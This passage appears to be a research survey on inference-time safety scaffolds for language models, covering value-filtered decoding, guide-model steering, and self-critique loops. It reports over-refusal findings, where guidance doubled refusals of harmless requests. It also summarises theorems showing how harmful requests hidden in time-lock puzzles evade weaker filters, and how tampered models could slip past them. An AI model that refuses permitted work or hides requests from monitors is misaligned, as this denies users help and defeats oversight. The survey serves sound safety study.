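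The first guarantee is that, for every prompt, the filtered model is at least as likely to give a safe response as the underlying model. As in the example, the current value is an average over the possible next tokens, and removing the lowest values from an average can't reduce it. Einbinder and colleagues prove the guarantee by applying this argument at each token, from the last back to the first.

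With exact values, the filter would make nearly every response safe. If the text so far has a value of at least the threshold c, at least one next token will keep it at or above c, because the current value is the average of the values of the possible next tokens. A finished response has a value of 1 if it is safe and 0 if it is unsafe, so any threshold above zero rules out the token that would complete an unsafe response. The only exception is a prompt for which no first token reaches the threshold. A real filter therefore fails mostly because of errors in its estimates and the limited number of tokens it can try at each step.

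The second guarantee limits unnecessary interventions. A response can be heading for a safe ending and still pass through a stretch where it looks risky, in which case the filter changes it for no reason. If p is the underlying model's chance of responding safely, and is the same for every prompt, the share of safe responses that the filter disturbs is at most

c/(1 − c) × (1 − p)/p

For c = 0.1, the first factor is 1/9. If the model responds safely 90% of the time, the second factor is also 1/9, and the bound is about 1.2%. If the model responds safely 20% of the time, the second factor is 4, and the bound is about 44%. At 10%, the bound reaches 100% and guarantees nothing. When p varies between prompts, the theorem averages the second factor over the safe responses. This gives the same formula, with the model's overall rate of safe responses in place of p.

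The proof shows why a worse model gets a weaker guarantee by tracking the odds that a response will turn out unsafe. For the model that is safe 90% of the time, these odds start at 1 to 9. For the value to fall below 0.1, the odds would have to rise above 9 to 1, an 81-fold increase. Among responses that end safely, the odds behave like a gambler's fortune in a fair game, neither rising nor falling on average. The chance that they ever grow 81-fold is therefore at most 1 in 81, which gives the 1.2% figure. For the model that is safe 20% of the time, the odds start at 4 to 1 and need to grow only 2.25-fold, so even its safe responses start close to the threshold. A lower threshold would disturb fewer safe responses, but the filter would then step in later and less often.

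### What remains when the values are estimates

Nobody can compute the exact value, since that would require knowing how every possible continuation ends. Einbinder and colleagues use a classifier's estimates instead, so neither theorem applies as it stands. At a cutoff of 0.5, the classifier detected between about 53% and 78% of unsafe responses, depending on the dataset and how much of the response it was given.

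Calibration can restore the limit on unnecessary interventions. The researchers collect safe responses from the underlying model and record the lowest estimated value each one reaches. They then set c so that only a chosen share α of these responses fall below it. On future prompts of the same kind, the filter will intervene in at most a share α of safe responses on average, however poor the classifier is.

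The safety guarantee has no corresponding repair. A classifier that scored responses at random could pass the same calibration, disturb 5% of safe responses as promised, and remove no harm. The calibrated guarantee therefore protects usefulness, and operators have to test whether the filter makes the model safer.

Einbinder and colleagues ran such tests with Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-4-E4B, using prompts from the public datasets HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF. In one set of results, the filter raised the share of harmless responses from 84% to 93.5% on HH-RLHF, from 86% to 92.5% on BeaverTails and from 76% to 93.5% on PKU-SafeRLHF. Controlled decoding, which only reweights tokens, reached 90.5%, 88.5% and 79.5% on the same datasets. The filter did better in 14 of 15 comparisons, most of which added random noise to the value estimates.

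Those gains required a generous allowance for unnecessary interventions. The results on HH-RLHF, with up to 40 candidate tokens per step, show how the outcome changes with α:

| Allowed share of safe responses disturbed (α) | Responses left unchanged | Judged harmless | Judged helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83% | 83.0% | 50.0% |
| 25% | 64% | 89.5% | 47.5% |
| 45% | 44% | 93.5% | 45.0% |
| 65% | 31% | 96.0% | 43.0% |
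| 85% | 13% | 96.0% | 42.0% |

At the strictest setting, the filter did not change most responses, and the model was no safer than it was without one. Most of the improvement came when the allowance rose to 45%, and raising it from 65% to 85% brought no more. At that point, the filter often found no acceptable token among its 40 candidates and had to use the least bad one.

The decline in helpfulness is probably less serious than it looks. The judge counted a response as helpful if it did what the user asked, even if the request was unethical, and as unhelpful if it refused or offered a safe alternative. Part of the decline therefore comes from the filter blocking harmful responses, as intended. The safety figures are also uncertain because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both labelled the classifier's training data and judged the results, so the filter may have partly learned that model's biases.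 However, the judge's ratings matched the researchers' own on 256 of the 280 responses they checked by hand.

Unlike a blocking filter, this one can also lead the model to a useful answer. When Mistral was asked for tips for an aspiring jewel thief, it began to offer some, and the filter steered it into advice on appraising and collecting jewellery. In other examples, the filter turned a response that would have been safe into an unsafe one. Errors in the filter's estimated values caused these failures, which exact values would have prevented.

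### Harm that a cheap filter cannot detect

Better classifiers will make fewer of these errors, but Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that a good enough filter need not exist.

The proof assumes time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is a sealed message that takes little work to create and a great deal to open. In the standard version, opening it means squaring a number, keeping the remainder after division by n, and repeating this a very large number of times. The puzzle's maker built n by multiplying two large primes, and knowing them gives a shortcut. Cryptographers believe that everyone else has to do the squarings one after another, and that extra processors don't help.

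The theorem shows that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there could be a model and a second source whose prompts make that model produce harmful output. No filter that runs much faster than the model could distinguish these prompts from the innocent ones, because the harmful request is hidden in a puzzle that the model has time to solve and the filter does not. Ball and colleagues require the filter to accept innocent prompts, which rules out a filter that refuses everything.

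The result depends on the filter having much less computing time than the model. Ball and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that anyone with a trustworthy filter as capable as the model could use the filter in the model's place. If the filter isn't trustworthy, the alignment problem has only moved from the model to the filter. But the theorem doesn't cover an operator who uses a filter as powerful as the model. A companion theorem covers output filters and allows them to run longer than the model. It needs an even more artificial setting, in which whether a response is harmful depends on the solution to a puzzle hidden in the text, and neither the model nor the filter has access to the standard of harm.

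Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) explain in *Lecture 18*, their notes on a lecture by Gluch, that the proof builds a new, malicious model around an ordinary one. It does not show that an honestly trained model has the same weakness. Ball and colleagues themselves call their model's behaviour contrived, but they argue that flaws which looked equally contrived later mattered, such as the one that thieves exploited in 2016 to steal over $60 million through Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform.

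The theorem is a good reason not to promise that a low-compute filter will catch everything. But it proves only that a bad case exists and gives no estimate of how common such cases are, so it is no reason to expect a high failure rate in ordinary use. Jev stopped nearly all the harmful prompts in its test, which were written in plain language.

The theorem matters most when the operator has reason to distrust the model, for example because someone may have tampered with its training. A filter could then pass every test on ordinary requests and still miss the cases the tampering was meant to enable. The theorem applies to filters that use only a model's inputs and outputs. It does not cover filters that also use the model's internal state, as the classifier in value-filtered decoding does, so it leaves open whether that extra information would be enough to catch those cases.

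An earlier paper, *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023), reaches a related conclusion without cryptography. It treats a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part. Alignment reduces the weight of the bad part without removing it. If the two parts are distinct enough, some input will make the whole model behave almost entirely like the bad part, however small that weight becomes. The input length that suffices grows logarithmically as the bad behaviour becomes rarer, so making the behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only a fixed amount to that length.

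Wolf and colleagues prove the same for best-of-N, even with a perfect grader. The input must be longer, but the extra length again grows only with the logarithm of N. Both results assume that the user receives something the model wrote, so they don't apply to a filter that can refuse.

### Does filtering leave a floor of harm?

These theorems leave open whether filters around real models stop reducing harm before it reaches zero. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) reports that they do. It uses the term "harm floor" for the rate of harmful output that remains however much filtering an operator adds.

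They collected prompts about cybersecurity and unsafe prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, and tested three main filters. The first was a form of best-of-N that scored responses by keywords. The second also took the length of the response and signs of confidence into account. The third used some of its draws to estimate a normal level of risk, then accepted a response below that level. Each filter could query the model 1, 4, 16 or 64 times per prompt. The keyword filter did best:

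| Underlying model | Harmful with 1 query | With 16 queries | With 64 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 (3 billion weights) | 42% | 28% | 26% |
| Nemotron-Super (70 billion) | 31% | 18% | 15% |
| Nemotron-3-Super (120 billion) | 24% | 12% | 9% |

With 64 queries, the other two filters left 10% to 29% of responses harmful. Dutt and colleagues conclude that the harmful rate levels off above zero for every model and filter. They suggest that eliminating the remaining harmful responses may require changing what the model can represent or how it reasons.

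The numbers support only the weaker conclusion that the improvement had clearly slowed. For every combination of model and filter, the rate still fell by two or three percentage points between 16 and 64 queries. For the largest model with the keyword filter, that drop was a quarter of the remaining harm. The rate may have been approaching a floor, or it may have been continuing to decline slowly. The paper doesn't give the number of prompts, so it is hard to know how reliable a two-point difference is.

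The paper's theory does not settle the matter either. It gives a lower bound on the harmful rate that filtering can achieve for any fixed number of queries, but that bound may shrink towards zero as the number of queries grows. One such bound is inversely proportional to the number of queries. Another stays constant, but it assumes that cryptography conceals which responses are harmful, much as in the work of Ball and colleagues.

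As in the best-of-64 test on HEx-PHI, far more harm remains than chance would produce. If each response from the smallest model had a 42% chance of being harmful regardless of the prompt, all 16 would be harmful for about one prompt in a million, but the measured harm rate was 28%. Again, either the model almost never responds safely to some prompts, or the filter fails to select safe responses.

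There are good reasons to suspect that the filter missed harmful responses because it matched keywords. Dutt and colleagues report that the responses it missed typically had an educational framing, or included a disclaimer alongside usable instructions. A filter that assessed meaning might catch both. However, a stronger filter with several layers of checks, including one in which a model criticised the response, also missed some harmful responses. This counts somewhat against the explanation, although that filter also relied partly on matching patterns.

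The labels alone could have created a floor. A program, rather than people, judged whether responses were harmful by looking for features such as step-by-step instructions and hacking terms, and for signs of refusal. By that standard, a lesson on how to secure a network could count as harmful. If the program wrongly marked one safe response in ten as harmful, and the filter did not happen to avoid those responses, the measured rate of harmful responses would stay near 10% even if no harm got through. Cognetti and Krishnamachari found a similar problem with their keyword test, which counted any response without a recognised refusal as an answer. When they read 40 of the answers to harmful prompts, six were safe.

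The three filters also had to return one of the model's responses, so the study did not test the simplest way to remove the remaining harm, which is to refuse whenever every candidate looks risky. A filter that could do this would have reduced the harm rate further, but it would also have refused some harmless requests. The study measured how well filters can choose among responses, so its lower limit on the harm rate does not apply to filters that can block every response.

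The researchers could find where the floor comes from by having people label the responses and using those labels as the filter's risk scores. Any remaining harm would then come from prompts for which the model had produced no safe response in 64 attempts. Such harm would be evidence of a limit in the underlying model, at least for this kind of filter.

The study shows how much the result of filtering depends on the underlying model. With 64 queries, the keyword filter lowered the harmful rate by 15 or 16 percentage points for all three models. That was a 38% reduction for the model with the highest initial rate and a 63% reduction for the model with the lowest. The models also differ in size, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of safety training.

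## Giving alignment to models that were never aligned

Reranking and filtering mostly choose among outputs the underlying model would write anyway. Researchers can use a model that has only been pretrained to test whether a scaffold can add a disposition that training left out.

Early attempts aimed to reduce toxic language. In 2020, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues published *RealToxicityPrompts*, a large collection of sentence openings from web pages, and showed that models such as GPT-2 could continue even innocuous openings with abuse. They tried banning offensive words, shifting probability away from toxic tokens, and adjusting the model's activations as it wrote. These methods reduced toxicity, some only slightly, but none eliminated it. Later work mostly tried to make the model write as an aligned assistant would instead of removing bad words.

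### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the idea behind this approach the "Superficial Alignment Hypothesis". They proposed that a model gains its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If so, a small number of examples should be enough to align a model. They fine-tuned the 65-billion-weight version of Meta's LLaMA on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses, without reinforcement learning. Human judges found its response as good as or better than that of GPT-4, then the leading model, in 43% of comparisons.

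Only 13 of the 1,000 examples showed the model declining a harmful request. It responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent, and it did worse when the malice was implicit. These samples are small, but they suggest that a model can learn an assistant's manner faster than it learns when to refuse.

LIMA still changed the model's weights, and *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* examined whether that was necessary. The researchers collected 1,000 responses from an aligned Llama 2 model and compared each token with what the pretrained-only version would have written next. The aligned model's top token was also the pretrained model's top token at 77.7% of positions, and was among the pretrained model's top three at 92.2%. The differences clustered near the start of responses and often involved words such as "However", "cannot" and "sorry".

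This comparison makes the two models look more alike than they are. The pretrained-only model always had the aligned model's text as context, so once a response began with "I cannot", it only had to continue a refusal. The figures show that it can do this, but not that it would start a refusal itself. A single different token near the beginning can determine whether the user gets a refusal or a set of instructions.

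The paper's scaffold, URIAL, therefore tries to get the opening right. It places about 1,000 tokens of fixed text before every request: a description of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, followed by three sample exchanges. In one of them, a user asks how best to torture a friend who stole some money, and the reply sympathises, explains why torture is wrong and suggests better ways to handle the theft. ChatGPT then scored the safety of responses to 200 harmful prompts on a scale from 1 to 5:

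| Underlying model | Request alone | URIAL, 3 examples | URIAL, 8 examples | Fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.57 | 4.29 | 4.97 | 5.00 |
| Mistral-7B | not reported | 4.92 | 5.00 | 4.75 |
| Llama-2-70B | 1.50 | 4.96 | not reported | 5.00 |

Ordinary examples did much less. Llama-2-7B scored 1.97 with plain question-and-answer pairs and 2.17 with examples retrieved to match each request. The largest model reached 4.88 with the description and a single example about renewable energy. Nothing in that example concerned harm, so the model must have inferred from the description and the tone how such an assistant would treat a harmful request. This is good evidence that pretraining had already given it the behaviour in some form.

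The evidence is more limited for other abilities. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* says that mathematics, programming and agent tasks may still need fine-tuning. Increasing the number of examples from three to eight made Llama-2-7B safer but slightly less helpful.

### Adjusting only the last layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of alignment is superficial. A language model first turns the text so far into a list of numbers, h, which summarises everything it has computed. Its last layer, a matrix W, then converts h into a logit for each token. Chen and colleagues took pretrained-only LLaMA 2 models and added a correction to that matrix alone:

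new logits = (W + ΔW) × h

The researchers trained ΔW by distillation, adjusting it until the model's token probabilities matched those of the aligned version on the same text as closely as possible. ΔW can restyle the output, but it can't change the computation that produces h. Although ΔW consists of weights, it acts much like a scaffold that adds an amount to each token's logit.

The results for the model with 7 billion weights were:

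| Version of LLaMA 2 7B | Harmful responses | School mathematics | Truthful and informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 66% | 3.7% | 34% |
| With the URIAL prompt | 7% | 4.9% | 41% |
| Fine-tuned on the LIMA examples | 84% | 5.8% | 42% |
| With a corrected last layer | 0% | 14.0% | 66% |
| Fully aligned version | 0% | 23.0% | 68% |

The corrected model refused as reliably as the aligned one but gained only about half as much in mathematics. In one of the paper's examples, a question about the total price of some pastries, the corrected model set out the steps as the aligned model did but added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894 instead of $694. The gain was smaller because, although a tidy layout helps with arithmetic, the model has to compute the right digit before the last layer, and the correction can't change those earlier layers. A refusal needs no such computation,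 because much the same opening suits thousands of different requests. The last layer only has to detect from h that the request is harmful. The correction's success at this suggests that the pretrained-only model already represented the difference between harmful and harmless requests but didn't use it.

Fine-tuning on the LIMA examples made the model more harmful, probably because a pretrained-only model often fails to answer a question at all, so teaching it to answer also helps people with bad intentions.

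The zero in the table comes from a limited test. Chen and colleagues trained on 421 questions from AdvBench, a set of plainly worded harmful requests, and tested on 100 others from the same set. They counted only responses that a GPT judge gave the worst possible harm score. They didn't test harmless requests that sound dangerous, so the corrected model may refuse those too, although its mathematics scores show that it didn't refuse everything.

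The method also depends on training, since everything in ΔW came from a model that Meta had aligned at considerable expense. The experiment therefore shows that refusal is easy to copy, but not that a pretrained-only model would develop it on its own.

A second version of the correction takes the model's highest logits as input instead of h, so it can be moved between models. Trained on the 7B pair and attached to the pretrained-only 13B model, it cut harmful responses from 80% to zero and raised the mathematics score from 6.6% to 16.8%. The researchers then attached it to an aligned 7B model whose safety they had deliberately destroyed by fine-tuning it to take on a new identity. That model gave harmful responses 96% of the time. The correction reduced this to 8%, while the URIAL prompt reduced it only to 93%.

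The same prompt had reduced harmful responses from 66% to 7% on the pretrained-only model. A prompt can only make a model favour some of its existing tendencies over others. The pretrained-only model still had a tendency to refuse that examples could elicit, but the damaging fine-tuning had apparently made that tendency very hard to elicit. The correction supplied the missing preference itself. These results suggest that a model that has learned the wrong disposition can be harder to fix with a prompt than one that has learned none.

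Results also depend on the model family. A corrected last layer reduced the share of harmful responses from 92% to 12% in Mistral and from 29% to zero in a small Qwen model from Alibaba. URIAL did about as well as the correction on Mistral, but Chen and colleagues could not report a score for it on Qwen because the model often gave empty responses.

### How much information adaptation takes

Chen and colleagues treat whatever the last layer can't supply as deep knowledge. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, ask instead how much information someone has to add to a model before it performs well, since they see no reason to single out that layer. They define a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. A program that can use a pretrained model's weights, without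 counting them toward its length, may be far shorter than one that starts from nothing. The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that, with a pretrained model available, a very short program is enough for many hard tasks.

No procedure is guaranteed to find the shortest program, so the researchers built many programs and recorded the length and score of each. A program's length includes any text or weights it carries. They compressed the text with the model itself. A passage to which the model assigns probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits, so text the model can easily predict adds almost nothing to the program's length.

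They compared three ways of adapting models with 3 to 32 billion weights to school mathematics, English–French translation and following precise instructions. Prompts, including URIAL, gave the shortest programs but brought only what the paper calls "modest gains". Programs that carried a subset of training examples and fine-tuned the model on them were longer and did better. Programs that carried a set of small weight changes were the longest and scored highest.

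Even a very short program could help a strong model a lot. None of the three pretrained-only models scored above 29.6% in mathematics on its own. A program of 4,358 bits, about the length of a short paragraph, raised the score of the largest, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. A 151-kilobyte program raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs barely improved on that.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also applied their method at different stages of training. With random weights, the best program they found for Olmo 3 7B solved 1.1% of the mathematics problems. After pretraining, the best program solved 67.6%, but it was about 600 kilobytes long. After fine-tuning, programs longer than about one kilobyte made hardly any difference, because fine-tuning had already brought the model close to its best performance.

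For the smallest model, SmolLM3, fine-tuning did more than that. Before fine-tuning, the best mathematics score was 58.4%, with a 6.2-gigabyte program, roughly the size of the model's weights. Fine-tuning raised this to 82.8%. Either fine-tuning added ability that the pretrained-only model lacked, or the researchers failed to find a better program. The models' fine-tuning data also included the training sets for the mathematics and instruction tests, which probably exaggerates the effect.

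These results weaken one of Chen and colleagues' conclusions. On Olmo 3 7B, correcting only the last layer gave longer and less accurate programs than the alternatives. The method's shortfall in mathematics may therefore partly reflect its inefficiency, which makes the shortfall weaker evidence that the missing ability lies deep in the model. The finding about refusal is unaffected, because the method was enough for refusal despite being inefficient.

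The study did not include a safety task. URIAL's prompt is 671 words long, so a few kilobytes of text seem to be enough to get a capable model to refuse plainly harmful requests. There is no comparable estimate of how much text a model needs to resist disguised requests or to tell users unwelcome truths.

### Steering with a smaller aligned model

A guide model adds more information than a prompt can, because it contributes fresh probabilities at every token. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, derived the method from the formula for ideal reinforcement learning, in which a response's reward sets the factor that multiplies its old probability. Dividing the probability an aligned model gives a response by the probability its pretrained-only version gives it therefore recovers that factor, apart from a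 constant. This ratio shows what fine-tuning rewarded, and a program can apply it to a large model by multiplying the large model's probabilities by the ratio from a small pair.

In the paper's illustration, a user asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small aligned model answers with a place but can't identify the right one. The large pretrained-only model has learned the right city but is just as likely to give the year of birth. The small pair's ratio lowers the probability of the year without favoring any of the candidate cities, so the large model's knowledge determines which city is chosen. In tests on three model families, using a larger pretrained model mainly made the answers more factual, while using a larger fine-tuned model mainly made them more helpful.

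Guidance can shift a model's output much further than reranking can. If the guides multiply the weight of each of a refusal's first five tokens by 10, they multiply the weight of that whole opening by 100,000 before rescaling. Best-of-N would need at least 100,000 draws for a comparable boost.

The underlying model still influences the outcome, because guidance multiplies its probabilities instead of replacing them. Suppose a guide pair multiplies the odds of an honest response to a flawed business plan by 50. A model whose odds of honesty start at 1 to 10 ends up at 5 to 1, and is honest 83% of the time. A model that starts at 1 to 1,000 ends up at 1 to 20, and is honest 5% of the time. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* derives the same relationship for fine-tuning, showing that even with a perfect reward, a fine-tuned model inherits the biases of the model it started from. The paper's remedy is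 to choose the token with the highest ratio, ignoring the starting model's biases, but only among tokens that are already plausible under the aligned model.

Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, tested the same method with 7B guides and a pretrained-only Llama 2 with 70 billion weights:

| Model | Toxic continuations | School mathematics | Truthful and informative answers |
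|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, pretrained only | 67.4% | 9.6% | 53.9% |
| 7B aligned guide alone | 0% | 23.0% | 81.3% |
| 70B with the guides | 0% | 32.0% | 85.1% |
| 70B, aligned directly | 0% | 51.8% | 79.6% |

Neither the guide nor the model it steered was ever toxic on this test. In mathematics, the guided model beat both the guide and the unguided model, so the method did combine their abilities. It gained only about half as much as direct fine-tuning, which is close to what Chen and colleagues got from the last layer. Again, refusal-like behaviour transferred fully, but competence only partly.

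A guide with the right skill can narrow the gap. With a guide that the researchers had fine-tuned on mathematics problems, the 70B model scored 53.9%. The guide alone scored 40.6%, and a 70B model with the same fine-tuning scored 67.9%. The large model added little on programming tests, where the guided 70B model scored 70.7% on one test, compared with 68.9% for the guide alone, and did worse than its guide on the other.

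The mathematics guide had also learned from its training data to write four hash symbols before the final answer. The guided models had never trained on those data, but they followed the format in over 99.7% of their responses. A guide can therefore supply behaviour that reranking could not in practice, because the behaviour would almost never appear among a model's own samples. However, a format is easy to impose because it requires no knowledge about the question.

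*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) combined the models' predictions byte by byte instead of token by token. A guided Llama 3.1 again consistently outperformed both the pretrained-only model and the small guide.

### Guidance across model families

Token-level guidance normally requires models with the same vocabulary. AlignBeam (Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) removes that requirement. At each step, it converts the guide's 50 most probable tokens to text, finds the matching tokens in the underlying model's vocabulary, and averages the two models' probabilities for those tokens. Averaging gives the guide more influence than multiplying would. If the guide assigns "Sorry" a probability of 80%, the average is at least 40%, however low the underlying model's probability for it is.

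The guide helps generate only the first few tokens, usually six. The program keeps three different openings, the underlying model completes each one without the guide, and a small judge model picks the safest response.

The guide was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small aligned model. The researchers used it to steer two pretrained-only models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B-Base, and three models specialised in medicine, finance and mathematics that mostly complied with harmful requests. They measured refusals on AdvBench and on WildJailbreak, whose prompts wrap the harmful request in several sentences of misleading context:

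| Underlying model | AdvBench refusals, before and after | WildJailbreak refusals, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% → 94.4% | 13.3% → 19.7% |
| MedLlama-3-8B | 40.2% → 91.7% | 14.1% → 16.2% |
| Finance-Llama3-8B | 29.6% → 94.8% | 42.7% → 33.2% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 11.2% → 80.6% | 11.5% → 15.0% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 91.9% → 95.8% | 16.1% → 20.9% |

On the simple requests, four of the models gained between 51 and 77 percentage points. Qwen3-8B-Base gained only 4, because it already refused nearly everything. On the disguised requests, the gains were between 2 and 6 points, but the finance model lost 9.5.

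A program counted these refusals by looking for phrases such as "I cannot", which can understate or overstate gains in safety. Chawla and colleagues attribute the finance model's loss to polite refusals that the phrase list misses. The benchmark's own judge, which assessed the responses for harm, still found a decline, though a smaller one, from 43.2% safe to 41.4%. The paper describes the phrase count as conservative for AdvBench, but the AdvBench judge found smaller gains for the same four models, between 20 and 46 points, because it had already counted many of the unguided models' incoherent responses as harmless.

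AlignBeam does so well on simple requests because whether a model refuses is settled in its first few tokens. In a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B, mixing in the guide for three tokens raised refusals on AdvBench to 92.7%, and extending this to twenty tokens added less than five points. But the researchers guided the mathematics model for twenty tokens because, after only six, it would begin to refuse and then give the harmful answer anyway. Chawla and colleagues attribute the poor results on WildJailbreak to the short guided opening, since the harm there can come later in the response. The same problem applies to an honest assessment of a business plan, because a guide can make the response start in a critical tone, but after six tokens the underlying model has to find the flaw by itself.

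In an even simpler intervention, the researchers began Llama-3.1-8B's response with a stock refusal and let the model continue, and refusals on AdvBench reached 97.7%. Instructing the model to be safe did not help, with refusals at 15.6% compared with 17.5% for the model alone. URIAL's results suggest that a pretrained-only model needs demonstrations of the behaviour.

The guide's mistakes also carried over to the guided model, which refused more harmless requests. On OR-Bench-Hard, a benchmark of harmless requests that sound dangerous, Llama-3.1-8B refused 11.0% without guidance and 22.3% with it. On another set of 100 harmless requests, refusals rose from 10% to 26%. Giving the guide less weight barely changed the OR-Bench-Hard rate unless it also lost much of the safety gain. Two filters built on Llama Guard refused more of the OR-Bench-Hard requests, about 34.5%, but they also stopped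 more harmful requests.

### What predicts whether a guide will help

A guide model improves safety only if it is better than the underlying model at the task in question. When Chawla and colleagues applied AlignBeam to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already aligned, the model's rate of safe responses on WildJailbreak fell from 62.2% to 52.0%. The guide had raised the pretrained-only version's rate on the same prompts, but only to 30.1%. Evidently, Meta's fine-tuning had trained the model to resist disguised requests in a way that six tokens from a smaller model could disrupt but not reproduce.

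The guide's own alignment also matters, though how much is less certain. When Chawla and colleagues replaced the guide with its pretrained-only version, refusals on AdvBench fell from 94.4% to 69.4%, still far above the 17.5% for Llama-3.1-8B alone. They credit the remaining gain to the search over several openings. That explanation is doubtful, because removing the judge that picks the safest response did not reduce refusals when the guide was aligned. The pretrained-only guide may have contributed refusals of its own, absorbed from its pretraining data. Qwen3-8B-Base, a larger pretrained-only model from the same developer, refused 91.9% of the AdvBench requests without any scaffold.

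*To Intervene or Not* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) looked for warning signs across nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. It used nudging, which lets the underlying model write until the probability of its top token falls below a threshold, set here at 40%, and then takes the next token from a guide model. Some guides made the underlying model perform worse than it did alone. The choice of guide could matter more than anything else about the pair. On XSTest, Google's Gemma-2-9B scored 90% with a small Llama guide and 47% with a small Qwen guide.

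Using a guide from the same family as the underlying model did not always help. Qwen guides lowered the performance of Qwen models on all six benchmarks, while Llama and Gemma guides did about equally well inside and outside their own families. Success also did not seem to depend on how often the guide's suggestions were among the underlying model's 50 most likely tokens. That finding is weak, however, because with only nine pairs a correlation would have to be about 0.67 or stronger to be statistically significant.

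The most useful sign of trouble was how often the guide intervened. On three of the benchmarks, pairs in which it intervened more often scored significantly lower, and problems typically began when the guide wrote more than about 20% of the tokens. Gan and colleagues suggest that the guide tends to be unreliable at the same difficult points as the underlying model. A bad suggestion then leaves the underlying model less certain about what comes next, which leads to more interventions. Frequent intervention appears to be a symptom of poor performance rather than its cause, since limiting the guide to 15% of tokens made results worse. With a Qwen guide, the limit lowered Gemma's mathematics score from 54% to 46%.

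Gan and colleagues' own remedy, BlendIn, averages the two models' probabilities at each uncertain point, giving more weight to the more confident model. The paper reports relative gains of up to 50% over nudging on samples of 100 questions, but the largest is five more correct answers. On the full test sets, the improvements ranged from none to 4% and were mostly too small to distinguish from chance. Confidence is a poor substitute for accuracy here, because a guide that is confidently wrong still gets a large weight. They have no way to predict from the models alone which pairs will work, so they recommend measuring the intervention rate on a small sample, then testing any promising pair on the actual task.

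## Asking a model to correct itself

A guide model brings in preferences from outside. In a self-critique loop, the model judges and rewrites its own answer, so only the rules come from outside. The operator doesn't need a second model or access to token probabilities, which makes the loop one of the easiest scaffolds to build.

The rewritten answer will be better only if the model notices the fault, knows a better answer, and acts on its own criticism. Knowing a better answer is easy when any refusal will do. With the flawed business plan, the model may notice that its praise was empty and still not know what is wrong with the plan. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of methods that improve answers through written feedback, points out that a model's own feedback cannot identify information the model lacks.

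The loop can also spoil answers that were fine. Suppose a share g of the first answers are good, and one round repairs a share r of the bad answers and spoils a share s of the good ones. The share of good answers is then

g × (1 − s) + (1 − g) × r

Suppose each round of self-correction fixes a share r of bad answers and spoils a share s of good ones. If r is 50% and s is 5%, a model whose first answers are good 30% of the time improves to 63.5% after one round, while one that starts at 90% only reaches 90.5%. If r and s stayed the same in every round, both models would approach r/(r + s), or about 91%. In practice r probably falls, because the faults that survive the first round are the ones the model is worst at detecting.

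### From a training method to a scaffold

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, introduced the loop as a way to produce training data. They started with an Anthropic model trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm, and gave it requests that people had written to provoke harmful answers. One user wanted to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended an app. When the researchers asked it to identify anything harmful in that answer, it wrote that the hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. It then rewrote the answer to advise against hacking.

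Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles and ran four rounds of revision per request, choosing a principle at random for each round. A separate model trained on human judgements scored the answers as less harmful but also less helpful after every round. The first revision removed most of the harm. A revision loop can therefore produce behaviour that fine-tuning had not taught, at least in the models they used, which had up to 52 billion weights. They then trained a model that had only been pretrained on the revised answers, so the finished assistant did not need the loop.

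They also tried asking for a revision without a critique. In small models, critiquing first made the revisions less harmful, but in large ones it made hardly any difference. The 52-billion-parameter model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated even when the revision was an improvement. The request to remove harmful content seems to account for most of the improvement. Such a request is enough when every correction is towards caution, but it would not be enough for the business plan, where a wrong diagnosis leads to wrong advice.

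Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) asked in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* how large a model has to be before it can avoid harm on request. They added an instruction to avoid stereotypes, and in some tests also had the model reason about how to follow it, but they did not show the model an earlier answer to revise. In one question, a grandfather and grandson are trying to book a taxi with a phone, and the model has to say which of them is uncomfortable using the phone. The text gives no clue, so the right answer is that nobody can tell.

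The ability appeared at 22 billion weights, the next size up from 13 billion in the series. In the largest model, with 175 billion, the instruction and the reasoning together cut the bias score by 84%. More reinforcement learning from human feedback further reduced bias on this test, most when the model also had the instruction.

The instruction could overcorrect. On a question about admitting students to a law school course, the largest model favoured white students over Black students by 3 percentage points without the instruction, but favoured Black students by 7 points with the instruction and the reasoning. The researchers could also steer models the other way. When they asked for pronouns that matched employment statistics, the largest model's choices followed those statistics almost perfectly. Ganguli and colleagues were largely measuring the ability to follow instructions about bias,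 so the quality of the result depended on the quality of the instruction.

### Smaller models

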